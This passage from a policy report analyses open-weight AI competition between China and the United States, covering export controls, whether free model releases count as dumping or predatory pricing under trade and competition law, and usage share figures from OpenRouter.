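The digital loop begins when a lab publishes a model. Other developers download it and adapt it to their own tasks, and many publish the results. Labs then start their next models from the best of this work, and the better models attract more developers. DeepSeek, for example, trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to reason and says it can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance turned another Qwen model into a video-captioning tool, which in late 2025 was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. According to Epoch AI's data, Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while American ones rose from 213 to 622.

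The factory loop starts when companies adapt small models from open ones and use them in plants, warehouses and robots. This produces data that nobody can collect from the internet, such as camera images of faulty parts. Companies use the data to improve the models, which can then do harder jobs and generate more data. Luong thinks China is unusually well placed here because of its manufacturing base, its 5G networks and its data policy, which now lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. Small models also need few advanced chips, so American export controls, which target the training of the largest models, barely affect this loop.

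The evidence for the digital loop is fairly good, at least for sharing among developers, but the evidence for the factory loop is thin. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI used images from 5G cameras to improve quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20% and the factory saved more than one million yuan (about $140,000) a year. This shows that AI inspection can pay for itself, but not that the factory's data improved a model that anyone else uses. Manufacturers have good reasons to keep such data private. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered", and Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data.

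Even if the factory loop works as Luong describes, it only needs models to be free in China. A download in Brazil or Texas adds nothing to the loop unless the user publishes an improvement. The argument therefore gives Beijing a good reason to favor open models at home but a weaker one to share them abroad.

### The American case

The White House argued in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that American open models have "geostrategic value" because companies and researchers around the world could build on them, which would make American technology dominant. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support as unexpected, since some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. The plan left each developer to decide whether to publish its models, but said the federal government should "create a supportive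 environment for open models". In practice, it proposed a better market for computing power, with spot and forward prices like those for commodities.

The plan also led to the American AI Exports Program, through which the government helps groups of companies sell complete AI systems abroad, from chips to applications. The groups it selects can get financing, easier export licences and diplomatic help with deals. According to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), at least 51% of the hardware value should be American, the models should come from American-owned companies, and no group may use a Chinese open-weight model. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026. Officials said this was more than they had expected, but former officials said it was far fewer than expected.

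GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, says the programme may be a hurried response to the popularity of Chinese models, run by departments that disagree about its purpose, or an aggressive trade policy designed to tie other countries to American suppliers. Either way, it does little for open models in particular, because the terms GPPi describes don't favour American open-weight models over closed ones.

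Congress paid more attention to openness itself. Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, and a House subcommittee passed it five days later. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to support the adoption of American open models and identify the obstacles they face. It would also have the government publicise the risks of models from hostile countries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, interpreted this as a sign of anxiety in Washington. In November the House committee put "Build the American Alternative" first among its recommendations.

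American companies made a similar argument in an open letter on Microsoft's website (2026), writing that American leadership would depend on a strong open ecosystem across the whole economy rather than on a single frontier model.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable, but in the same statement he reaffirmed American support for open-weight models. That support seems to have limits. In June the Commerce Department had asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, though it later lifted the restriction. If the department worried about foreigners using these models through an API, it probably would not have welcomed Anthropic publishing their weights.

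### Do norms travel with the models?

Both governments expect a country that builds on another's models to take on more than the software. In a June 2026 journal article, which Cheung and Wang translate in part, Zhang and Xu put this most explicitly. They describe open weights as a "digital public good" and write that countries that adopt them will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". They call this "using technology to carry rules" and consider it more sustainable and persuasive than exporting the rules alone.

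American critics of Chinese models fear much the same effect. Luong warns that the United States could lose its ability to set the standards and norms for AI development. The chairmen of the House committees write that a company that adopts a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it.

This is a hypothesis, and it combines technical standards with governance norms, which may spread differently. Technical standards, such as file formats or the way software calls a model, spread because people need them for their programs to work together. Governance norms, such as what a model should refuse or how much testing a developer owes the public, do not have to spread with them. An engineer in Nairobi can use Qwen's file formats and still retrain the model to change what it refuses.

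For the hypothesis to hold, adopters must keep the model's default behaviour after they download it, and they or their governments must come to regard that behaviour as normal. Zhang and Xu assume both steps when they use the word "naturally". Download figures, the most commonly cited evidence of China's influence, do not show whether either step happens.

### Strategy or rivalry

The House committee calls open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", and Cheung and Wang also consider Beijing's support a calculated strategy. Kotasthane and colleagues think the state more likely amplified something firms had started.

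The order of events supports Kotasthane and colleagues' view. The government promoted open-source software long before chatbots, for instance funding Red Flag Linux in the early 2000s as a replacement for Windows, and its 2017 AI plan encouraged open platforms. But Zhipu's flagship model was still closed in 2024, and Yang preferred closed development at the time. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months before the AI+ plan, and there is no evidence that the party or the government had a part in the release. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, told ChinaTalk that R1 changed the minds of the company's leaders, who saw that a lab could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API.

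Firms also disagree with each other, and sometimes internally, in ways that a central plan would not produce. ByteDance keeps its main models closed. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release the Qwen weights in full, while managers gave higher priority to API revenue. Kotasthane and colleagues cite Luong's paper as evidence of a deliberate doctrine, but Luong is more cautious, calling it "an open question" whether the approach reflects strategy or necessity.

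Beijing now has a strategy for open release, whoever began the practice, so the practice could end in two ways. A firm could stop because publishing no longer pays, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, without any change in state policy. Or the government could stop firms that would prefer to continue.

### Proposals for tiered control

Chinese scholars have long known that nobody can recall published weights, and several have proposed controls that depend on how sensitive the model is. At a discussion held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of control. Developers of basic open-source models would only have to file paperwork. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology that bears on national security would stay closed or be released only within strict limits.

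Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. The second criterion would probably have stopped Zhipu from releasing GLM-5.3, given how well that model finds and exploits software flaws.

An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang not to worry because few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that could threaten China, and the one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models. This argument would no longer hold if a Chinese model took the lead, and it does not apply to smaller models that criminals can afford to run.

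Chinese officials were already considering limits by the summer. Reuters reported in July that they had discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The story, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), linked the effort to concern about American models such as Mythos. The officials also raised the idea of treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. The Financial Times reported that the talks also covered the transfer of training data abroad and whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights.

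### Three thresholds

Kotasthane and colleagues propose three conditions under which such restrictions would make sense for Beijing, and they expect the conditions to be met roughly in sequence.

The first is consolidation. About 820 language models were registered with the Chinese authorities by early 2026. The government cannot easily coordinate hundreds of developers, but it could coordinate five to eight large ones, and the market is already consolidating.

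Next, foreign developers would have to depend so heavily on Chinese cloud services that leaving would be costly. Alibaba could then move them from free downloads to a paid API. Kotasthane and colleagues think this will take another 12 to 18 months. That seems optimistic, because foreign users can run the same models on American clouds.

The last condition is that further Chinese releases achieve little because American firms have already lost much of their pricing power and developers elsewhere keep pushing prices down. American labs can still charge high prices, so this condition has not been met.

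Restriction would also work only if other countries took a long time to replace the Chinese models. Kotasthane and colleagues think a delay of 12 to 18 months would give Beijing real bargaining power, and a delay of a few months almost none. In Raschka's figures for December 2026, the best American open-weight model is less than three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests the delay would be short. American developers might slow down without Chinese models to learn from, but they would also have a large market to themselves.

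Kotasthane and colleagues forecast that restrictions would most likely begin gradually in late 2028. Beijing might delay publishing weights by about six months, require licences for models above a certain size or capability, remove some abilities from the published version, or favour WAICO members.

### The October 2026 draft

Part of this happened two years early, when China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to the list. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the restricted category would include models with 2 trillion or more parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

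Restricted technology needs a licence, but the conditions depend on how it leaves the country. The Commerce Ministry explained these conditions to the state news agency Xinhua, and most of this table is based on Xinhua's report, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

| How foreigners get the technology | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or light version on a user's device | Not covered |
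| Weights that are already public | Not covered |
| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |
| Core technology of models trained on sensitive national data | Prohibited |

The ministry says automatic licences would let exporters proceed almost as soon as they report. A lab would therefore find it easier to publish a restricted model worldwide than to license it privately to one foreign bank. This is much looser than Chen's proposal to require security assessments of frontier models before release. WAICO members would get additional help, so joining would offer something that downloading a model does not.

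The draft is least clear on cybersecurity. It prohibits the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restricts technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI. The ministry cited the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure. However, a general model can have both abilities without being built for either, and the ministry's public explanations do not make clear whether the draft would cover a model like GLM-5.3. If it did, the draft would in effect be a safety rule for open releases, and possibly a strict one.

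For now, exporters must register certain transfers in advance. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the interim system did not prevent a release close to the frontier. Alibaba's commercial reasons explain its decision to withhold Qwen4-Max at least as well as the draft does.

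Public consultation closed on 15 November, and registration continues until a final list takes effect. The ministries have revised the list several times since 2001 and can do so again. The Commerce Ministry said it would remove technologies as they cease to be advanced (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). If the 2-trillion threshold stays, labs will need permission to publish their largest models, and officials who now promise to grant it automatically could later decide case by case.

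## Does free release count as dumping or predatory pricing?

China's draft export rules treat the largest models as technology the state might want to keep at home. Critics abroad complain instead that China exports too many models too cheaply. Some call this dumping, which in trade law means exporting a product below its normal value, usually its price in the home market. Others describe something closer to predatory pricing, a term from competition law for selling at a loss until rivals give up and then raising the price. Publishing weights for free fits neither definition well, although governments have other tools they could apply to the paid business around the weights.

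### The accusation

After the launch of Kimi K3, a writer for the magazine of the Swiss online retailer Digitec said that China "is engaging in AI dumping", as it had with solar panels and cars. *Kimi K3 Might Have Just Started a Crash of the US Economy* (Miessler, 2026) called the low prices a Communist Party plan to damage American labs and bring down the American stock market. *Invert the American Model* (2026), by the consultancy TechInsights, made the milder claim that Chinese labs' price cuts are part of a deliberate strategy. The America First Policy Institute's *Congressional Testimony* complains that American companies choose the cheapest model and treat subsidised Chinese firms like any other supplier.

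The most careful version of the dumping argument is in *Flooding the AI Frontier*, by bturtel, a blogger who runs an AI start-up. bturtel argues that Chinese subsidies let manufacturers sell at a loss until American factories closed, and that free models could similarly make it hard for American labs to justify spending billions on research, though this effect may be unintended.

American labs have joined in, though they mostly avoid the word "dumping". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, replied that the leading closed labs want the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Anthropic said it had never wanted a ban. Analysts quoted in Sing Tao Daily's *AI性價比遭中企輾壓 美巨頭聯手對抗* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI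 and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and had reason to talk down their competitors.

People who make these accusations usually claim that the models are priced too low and that the Chinese state covers the difference to hurt American firms. Neither claim quite matches what an antidumping investigation would have to establish.

### The legal test

The international definition of dumping grew out of an American statute, the Antidumping Act of 1921. In 1947 negotiators modelled Article VI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) on that law, and the Anti-Dumping Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) added detail in 1995. According to *Trade Remedies*, a guide for the US Congress (Casey, 2020), an importing country may add a special duty if the export price is below the product's normal value and the dumped imports cause, or threaten to cause, material injury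 to the domestic industry that makes a similar product.

The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the example of a company that sells a widget for $110 at home and $100 in the United States. The dumping margin is $10, so the duty is 10/100, or 10%, on top of any ordinary tariff.

The exporter's motive does not matter. An American law of 1916 punished importers only if they intended to harm an American industry, and hardly anyone used the law because intent was so hard to prove. The 1921 Act dropped that requirement.

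American competitors' prices do not affect the dumping margin either, because the margin compares DeepSeek's price abroad with its price in China. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5. That fourteenfold gap is not evidence of dumping. Prices in China are low too. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) described a deepening price war there, with companies offering discounts to capture market share.

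When the home price is a poor guide, for instance because the exporter also sells at a loss at home, investigators can use the price in a third country or the cost of production plus a reasonable profit. The United States classes China as a non-market economy, so the Commerce Department generally sets Chinese prices aside and values a product's materials, labour and electricity at prices from another country.

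This method can produce very large dumping margins. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Initiation of AD and CVD Investigations of Active Anode Material from China* (2025) lists alleged margins of 823 to 916% for active anode material, a form of graphite used in batteries. In February 2026, the department found that Chinese producers had both dumped the material and received unfair subsidies (*Final Affirmative Determinations in the Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Investigations*, 2026). An investigation that looked only at Chinese costs might therefore seem a promising way to challenge free models.

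### A margin on a price of zero

Moonshot's K3 weights are free to download in both China and the United States, so comparing the two prices gives a dumping margin of zero. Using a third country's price gives the same result, because the weights are free there too.

A cost-based comparison can give almost any answer, because the cost per copy depends on how many copies are counted. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that a frontier open-weight model costs about $200 million to train, which is $200 a copy over a million copies but $2 a copy over a hundred million. Nobody can say which number of copies is right, since one download may serve a million customers while another is a student's experiment, and people will go on making copies after the investigation ends.

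The total cost is also open to dispute. DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 covers only the last stage of training R1, and spread over a million copies it comes to 29 cents each. Nearly all the cost of a model comes before the first copy exists, and each further copy costs almost nothing. Solar panels raise these difficulties far less, because each panel uses up its own silicon, glass and labour.

Even if officials settled on $200, the duty would probably be zero, because customs officers usually collect antidumping duties as a percentage of the import price, which here is zero. The formula in the Cato example fails even earlier, because it would divide $200 by an export price of zero.

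A fixed charge per copy would avoid the division but raise very little money. A cloud company needs to import K3 only once to serve all its American customers, so it would pay $200 and could then copy it as often as it liked. Even if officials spread the $200 million over only a hundred copies, the charge would be $2 million, which a large cloud company could easily afford.

### Harm to American labs

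The evidence of injury is stronger. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) gives as its main examples OpenAI's price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's decision to drop a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Digital Journal's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) likewise attributes pressure on American prices to the new Chinese models, at a time when the American labs were looking for ways to make a profit. American trade officials count it as a sign of injury if imports push domestic prices down or prevent increases that would otherwise have happened, and Anthropic's dropped increase closely fits the second case.

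It is harder to show that Chinese releases caused prices to fall. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other and with Google, and the cost of serving a model has been falling, which would lower prices even without Chinese firms. Analysts told Jiang that falling service costs were one reason to expect further cuts in China. OpenAI's cut came soon after a series of strong Chinese releases, which suggests that those releases contributed but doesn't show how much.

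The damage to American labs also had limits, since they were losing some of their power over price but still earning most of the money. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash still cost 60% less per task than Luna after the 80% cut, with nearly the same score on a general index. If customers cared only about price, OpenAI would have had to cut further. Liu reports that in August 2026, Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

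An antidumping petition also needs the support of American producers who account for at least a quarter of the domestic industry's output, and for more than half of the output of those who take a position. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, which all develop their own models, signed the open letter that Jensen Huang led in July 2026 warning Washington against broad restrictions on open models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also voiced support. It is unclear how officials would measure a company's "output" of AI models, but a petition from OpenAI and Anthropic would very probably meet opposition from other American developers. The Commerce Department can open a case without a petition, but it rarely does.

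### Whether a download is an import

Antidumping duties apply to imported merchandise, and a downloaded file may not count as merchandise. The closest American precedent comes from Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which lets the U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) block imports that infringe American patents, copyrights or other intellectual property.

Two patent lawyers, Fues and Garg (2026), explain the case in *AI and Section 337 Investigations*. ClearCorrect, which made plastic teeth aligners, scanned patients' teeth in the United States and sent the scans to Pakistan. Staff there designed digital models of each stage of treatment and sent the files back, and ClearCorrect used them to print physical models and make the aligners in America. The ITC decided that the files from Pakistan were "articles" that infringed a competitor's patents. In 2015 the Court of Appeals for the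 Federal Circuit overturned that decision, holding that "articles" means material things. It relied on dictionaries, the wording of the rest of the statute and the impracticality of seizing a digital file at the border.

Judge Pauline Newman dissented, writing that the majority had refused to adapt an old statute to new technology. The ruling relied on a method of interpreting statutes that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Fues and Garg doubt that this reopens the question, because the Supreme Court's new approach puts even more weight on what words meant when Congress passed a law.

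The reasoning in *ClearCorrect* would carry over easily to a dumping case, although the decision would not bind the Commerce Department there because dumping falls under a different statute, which uses the word "merchandise". The US tariff schedule already lists "telecommunications transmissions" among things that do not count as goods. From 1998, WTO members also repeatedly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

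Someone could ship K3 on a hard drive, and the drive would count as goods, but nobody needs to ship it that way. Moonshot uploaded the files to Hugging Face, an American company, and American users download them from there, so it is hard to say when an import of K3 happens.

Paid API access presents the reverse problem. It has a price, so an investigator could compare what a Chinese lab charges customers at home and abroad. But the customer sends text to a computer and receives text back, which looks like a service, and antidumping law does not cover services. In 2009 the Supreme Court let the Commerce Department treat foreign uranium enrichment as a sale of goods because enriched uranium ultimately crossed the border, but an API customer receives no comparable product.

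Antidumping law therefore does not cover free weights, which have no price and probably are not imports, or the API, which is not a product in the customs sense. The law was not designed for either case, and free models are "dumped" only in a metaphorical sense.

### Subsidy law and other tools

The accusers' second claim, about state support, suggests a case under subsidy law. A country can impose countervailing duties on subsidised imports that injure its industry, whatever their price at home. The subsidies exist, and include provincial electricity discounts and cloud vouchers. But countervailing duties, like anti-dumping duties, apply to merchandise and are set as a percentage of the import price, so they fail for the same reasons.

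WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on using domestic goods instead of imported ones, which leaves one Chinese subsidy open to challenge. The state pays half the electricity bill of some of the largest data centres, provided they use only Chinese chips, according to the Bloomberg article *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*. Chips are goods, so a complaint on behalf of foreign chipmakers would not have to show that AI models are goods too. But the complaint would have little effect on American AI prices, and the United States would be in an awkward position to bring it, since its own export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China.

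Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 is far more flexible because it allows the US Trade Representative to respond to foreign policies that are "unreasonable" and burden American commerce. According to Mondaq, the office concluded an investigation of China's chip industry in December 2025, found that the state exercised "extraordinary control" over the industry to achieve dominance, and scheduled tariffs on Chinese semiconductors. An investigation of AI could use similar reasoning. The United States could then put tariffs on unrelated Chinese goods, or impose fees and restrictions on Chinese services, including paid API access, but these measures would not affect the model files on Hugging Face.

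OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in the summer of 2026 that his office was taking "a very close look" at how China spreads its AI. It also quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warning companies that "You can't use counterfeit goods". Bessent objected to copying rather than price. A 22 July post in Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026) tied the threat of sanctions to "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks". China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations lacked evidence and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

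Washington could also put Chinese labs on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to a foreign firm. Tom's Hardware reported that the Commerce Department had considered this in 2025 for several labs, including DeepSeek. The Standard's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* reported that in July 2026 the department was investigating Moonshot's use of American chips. A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to train its next Kimi model, but it would not stop anyone from using the one already released.

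A stronger measure, which the administration was reportedly weighing, would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful, partly because an amendment to the sanctions law protects the free import of "informational materials". American courts relied on that amendment in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok, though it is an open question whether model weights qualify. Sharma notes that the restrictions Congress has passed apply only to the government's own purchases. For example, a defence law of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Any American rule would also bind only American companies, so users elsewhere might lose an American host but could get the same model by another route, as Notebookcheck points out.

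The European Union's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, in force since 2023, lets the European Commission act against companies that do business in the EU with the help of foreign state money. It covers both goods and services and does not depend on customs, so Alibaba's cloud in Frankfurt would fall within its scope. The remedies would suit open weights poorly, however. The Commission can order a company to repay a subsidy, reduce its presence in the market, license technology on fair terms or publish the results of its research, but a lab that releases its weights has already done much of the last two.

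| Tool | Free weights | Paid API |
|---|---|---|
| Antidumping duty | No price margin, and probably no import | Has a price, but is a service |
| Countervailing duty | Probably no import | Is a service |
| Section 337 | Probably out of reach after *ClearCorrect* | Probably out of reach |
| Section 301 | Only retaliation against other trade | Fees or restrictions possible |
| Sanctions and hosting rules | Can deter hosts, but cannot remove copies | Can block customers and payments |
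| EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation | Possible in principle, but remedies fit badly | Within scope for firms active in the EU |

The tools that work at all work mainly on the paid business. A Just Security article in effect accepts this. It opposes both a ban and inaction, and favours testing the models while putting direct pressure on the Chinese developers.

### Predatory pricing

American officials have acknowledged, the Cato Institute notes, that antidumping rules "are not intended as a remedy for predatory pricing practices of firms". Predatory pricing falls under competition law, which applies to services as well as goods and does not require an import. The US Supreme Court set a demanding test for it in *Brooke Group* in 1993.

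Liggett, a small cigarette maker, had won customers with cheap generic brands. It accused a larger rival, Brown & Williamson, of selling generics below cost to force Liggett's prices up and protect the profits on branded cigarettes. The court found evidence of below-cost sales and of an intention to harm competition, but Liggett still lost. A plaintiff has to show both that the rival's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs and that the rival had a realistic prospect of recoupment, meaning that it could later earn back its losses by charging more than a competitive price. Without recoupment, the court reasoned, below-cost prices simply benefit consumers.

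It is doubtful that free weights meet even the cost part of the test. The Supreme Court has never said which measure of cost is appropriate, but many lower courts use average variable cost, roughly the cost of producing each additional unit. An extra copy of a model costs Moonshot almost nothing, so a price of zero is barely below cost. A court would have to count the training cost as well before it could call the price predatory, and it would then face the same problem of how many copies to divide that cost by.

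For the paid API, cost is easier to check, because independent hosts such as Groq and Fireworks sell access to the same models. These companies depend on the fees. They didn't pay to train the models, but they have to cover their chips and electricity. If one of them can sell access to DeepSeek's models at about the price DeepSeek charges, DeepSeek is probably not selling below its running costs. This check is imperfect, since some hosts are start-ups that spend investors' money to grow.

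### Earning the money back

Recoupment is the greater obstacle. A federal appeals court rejected a very similar argument about free software in 2006. Daniel Wallace, who wanted to sell an operating system, had sued IBM and other companies for distributing Linux under a licence that keeps it free, arguing that nobody could compete with a price of zero. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that predatory pricing requires the surviving firms to raise prices later, which the licence prevented because Linux and everything derived from it had to stay free. He concluded that open-source software has "nothing to fear from the antitrust laws".

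The comparison with Linux holds for weights that a lab has already published. If every American lab went out of business, hosts could still serve Kimi K3 at a competitive price. The comparison fails for future versions because the Linux licence requires improved versions that people distribute to be free as well, while nothing obliges Moonshot to publish Kimi K4.

A developer could therefore give away one version, wait for rivals to leave and charge for the next, but the last free version would limit the price. Suppose that hosts sell access to it at $4 per million tokens, and that customers would pay $3 more for a better, closed successor. The developer can charge at most $7, even with no rivals left. The limit falls back to $4 as soon as another lab publishes a model as good as the successor. The lead among open-weight models changed hands several times in 2026 alone, so a developer would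 have very little time to earn back $200 million.

Licences offer another possible route to recoupment, and their terms vary. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to the model without paying DeepSeek. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Sharma reports that its licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.

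That clause could let Moonshot collect part of the hosting profits that otherwise go to cloud companies. Losing those profits was the weak point in the economics of publishing a model. But a share of the hosts' income counts as recoupment under *Brooke Group* only if customers pay more than the competitive price. If Moonshot asked for too much, hosts could switch to a comparable model with looser terms.

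Moonshot's revenue also suggests that the release was not predatory. The company's API revenue has reportedly tripled since the release of K3, according to Sharma. A predator loses money at first and profits only after its rivals have gone. Moonshot gained paying customers within weeks, while all its rivals were still in business, so it had a good commercial reason to publish even if it never drove anyone out of the market. The revenue growth does not mean that the company was profitable. Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* reports that none of the Chinese labs is yet making money from open release, and that the expected payoff is influence rather than profit.

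The best argument for recoupment relies on the Chinese state. Training a frontier model costs so much that an American lab that gave up might not return when prices rose. No single Chinese firm could exploit this, because the others would undercut it. But Beijing could in principle make them all stop publishing at once, and its draft export rules would give it the legal means. The Supreme Court was sceptical of a similar theory in 1986, when American television makers accused a group of Japanese manufacturers of selling cheaply in the United States to take over the market. The alleged scheme had run for about two decades without producing monopoly profits, and the court thought it implausible that so many firms would bear losses for so long.

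A government can hold a price-fixing group together better than a private agreement can, but its involvement would also make an antitrust case against the group harder to win. In 2021 an American appeals court threw out a judgment against Chinese vitamin C exporters who had fixed prices, because it found that Chinese law required them to. If Beijing ordered AI labs to raise prices together, the labs could try the same defence.

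European competition law is stricter in one respect, since EU courts do not require proof that the accused company is likely to recoup its losses. But the company must be dominant in its market, and no Chinese lab is dominant in Europe.

### Solar panels and Huawei

Free models may do the damage people associate with dumping whether or not they meet its legal definition. People who accuse them of it most often cite solar panels. According to bturtel, China supplies about 80% of the solar supply chain after years of subsidies, and the lasting harm to America was the loss of suppliers and skilled workers that did not return when prices later rose. If free models made it unprofitable to train new ones, American engineers would similarly specialise in adapting other people's models, and fewer would know how to build one from scratch.

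This argument is stronger than the legal one because it does not depend on recoupment. A government that values industrial capacity for its own sake may accept never earning the money back. The solar case also shows that trade law offers limited protection even where it applies. The United States imposed antidumping duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012, with margins from 18% to 250%, but China still came to dominate the industry.

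But American AI is in a much better position than American solar manufacturing was. As bturtel concedes, several large American developers earn so much from other businesses that they can keep funding research while earning little from models. Google and Amazon could outlast a price war that would ruin a firm like OpenAI. Some American labs might shrink or merge, which would affect their shareholders and perhaps the pace of research, but the country would be unlikely to lose the ability to train models.

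Sharma prefers a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. State banks lent Huawei's customers the money to buy its equipment, on terms that competitors said no profit-seeking company could match. Poorer countries got networks they could not otherwise have afforded. In 2006 Huawei's Chinese rival ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit, and mobile subscriptions there grew more than tenfold in five years. Ethiopia also lost so much bargaining power that it split its next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. In the United States, the approved cost of removing Chinese equipment from rural networks rose from $1.9 billion to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

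Sharma acknowledges that a model's supplier, unlike the builder of a telephone network, loses its hold over the product once someone has downloaded it. But he thinks users will come to depend on what surrounds the file, including the chips, cloud services and training courses that Chinese companies offer with it, and above all on the next version, which only the developer can provide. In 2025, for instance, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. MERICS sees a similar danger that European companies will quickly come to depend on Chinese models as the basis for their own.

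Those who reject both comparisons point to the benefits for buyers. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that for many routine tasks a cheaper model is good enough and can cost up to 50 times less. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) shows that even the two committee chairmen investigating the delivery company DoorDash for using Chinese AI acknowledged its lower costs and greater customisation. Buyers of cheap solar panels gained too. The difference is that American hosts can compete to sell a Chinese model, with no payment to China unless the licence requires one, whereas nobody in America could copy a Chinese solar panel for free.

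The disagreement about dependence is over how hard it is to switch models. bturtel notes that there is no lock-in when a programmer uses a service such as OpenRouter, because they can often replace one model with another by changing a single setting. That is true of a company that only sends requests to a model. It is less true of one that has spent months fine-tuning Qwen on its own data, and hardly true of a ministry that acquired its model together with Huawei's chips, a cloud contract and trained staff. Sharma judges the dependence to be shallow so far, because a ministry can still move to an American model within a few months.

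## How widely free models are used

A free model can shape people's expectations of AI only where people use it. Nobody has a complete count of that use because downloaded models run on private servers. Most available figures indicate that Chinese open-weight models are now the most popular choice among programmers who pick their own open model. Most people, however, use ChatGPT or Gemini, with the behaviour that OpenAI or Google chose, rather than picking a model themselves.

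### Tokens on OpenRouter

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, which publishes how many tokens each model on its marketplace handles. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), analysed more than 100 trillion of these tokens. Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of late 2025. Over the year, they averaged about the same share as open models from other countries, while closed models from outside China kept about 70%.

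The Chinese share kept rising in 2026. In July the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. The autumn figures below come from two 2026 Yicai Global articles, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

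| Period | Models counted | Share of all OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, lowest week | All Chinese open-weight models | 1.2% |
| November 2024 to November 2025, average | All Chinese open-weight models | 13% |
| Late 2025, highest weeks | All Chinese open-weight models | Nearly 30% |
| 7–13 September 2026 | Leading Chinese models | 48% |
| 16–22 November 2026 | Six Chinese models in the top nine | 53% |

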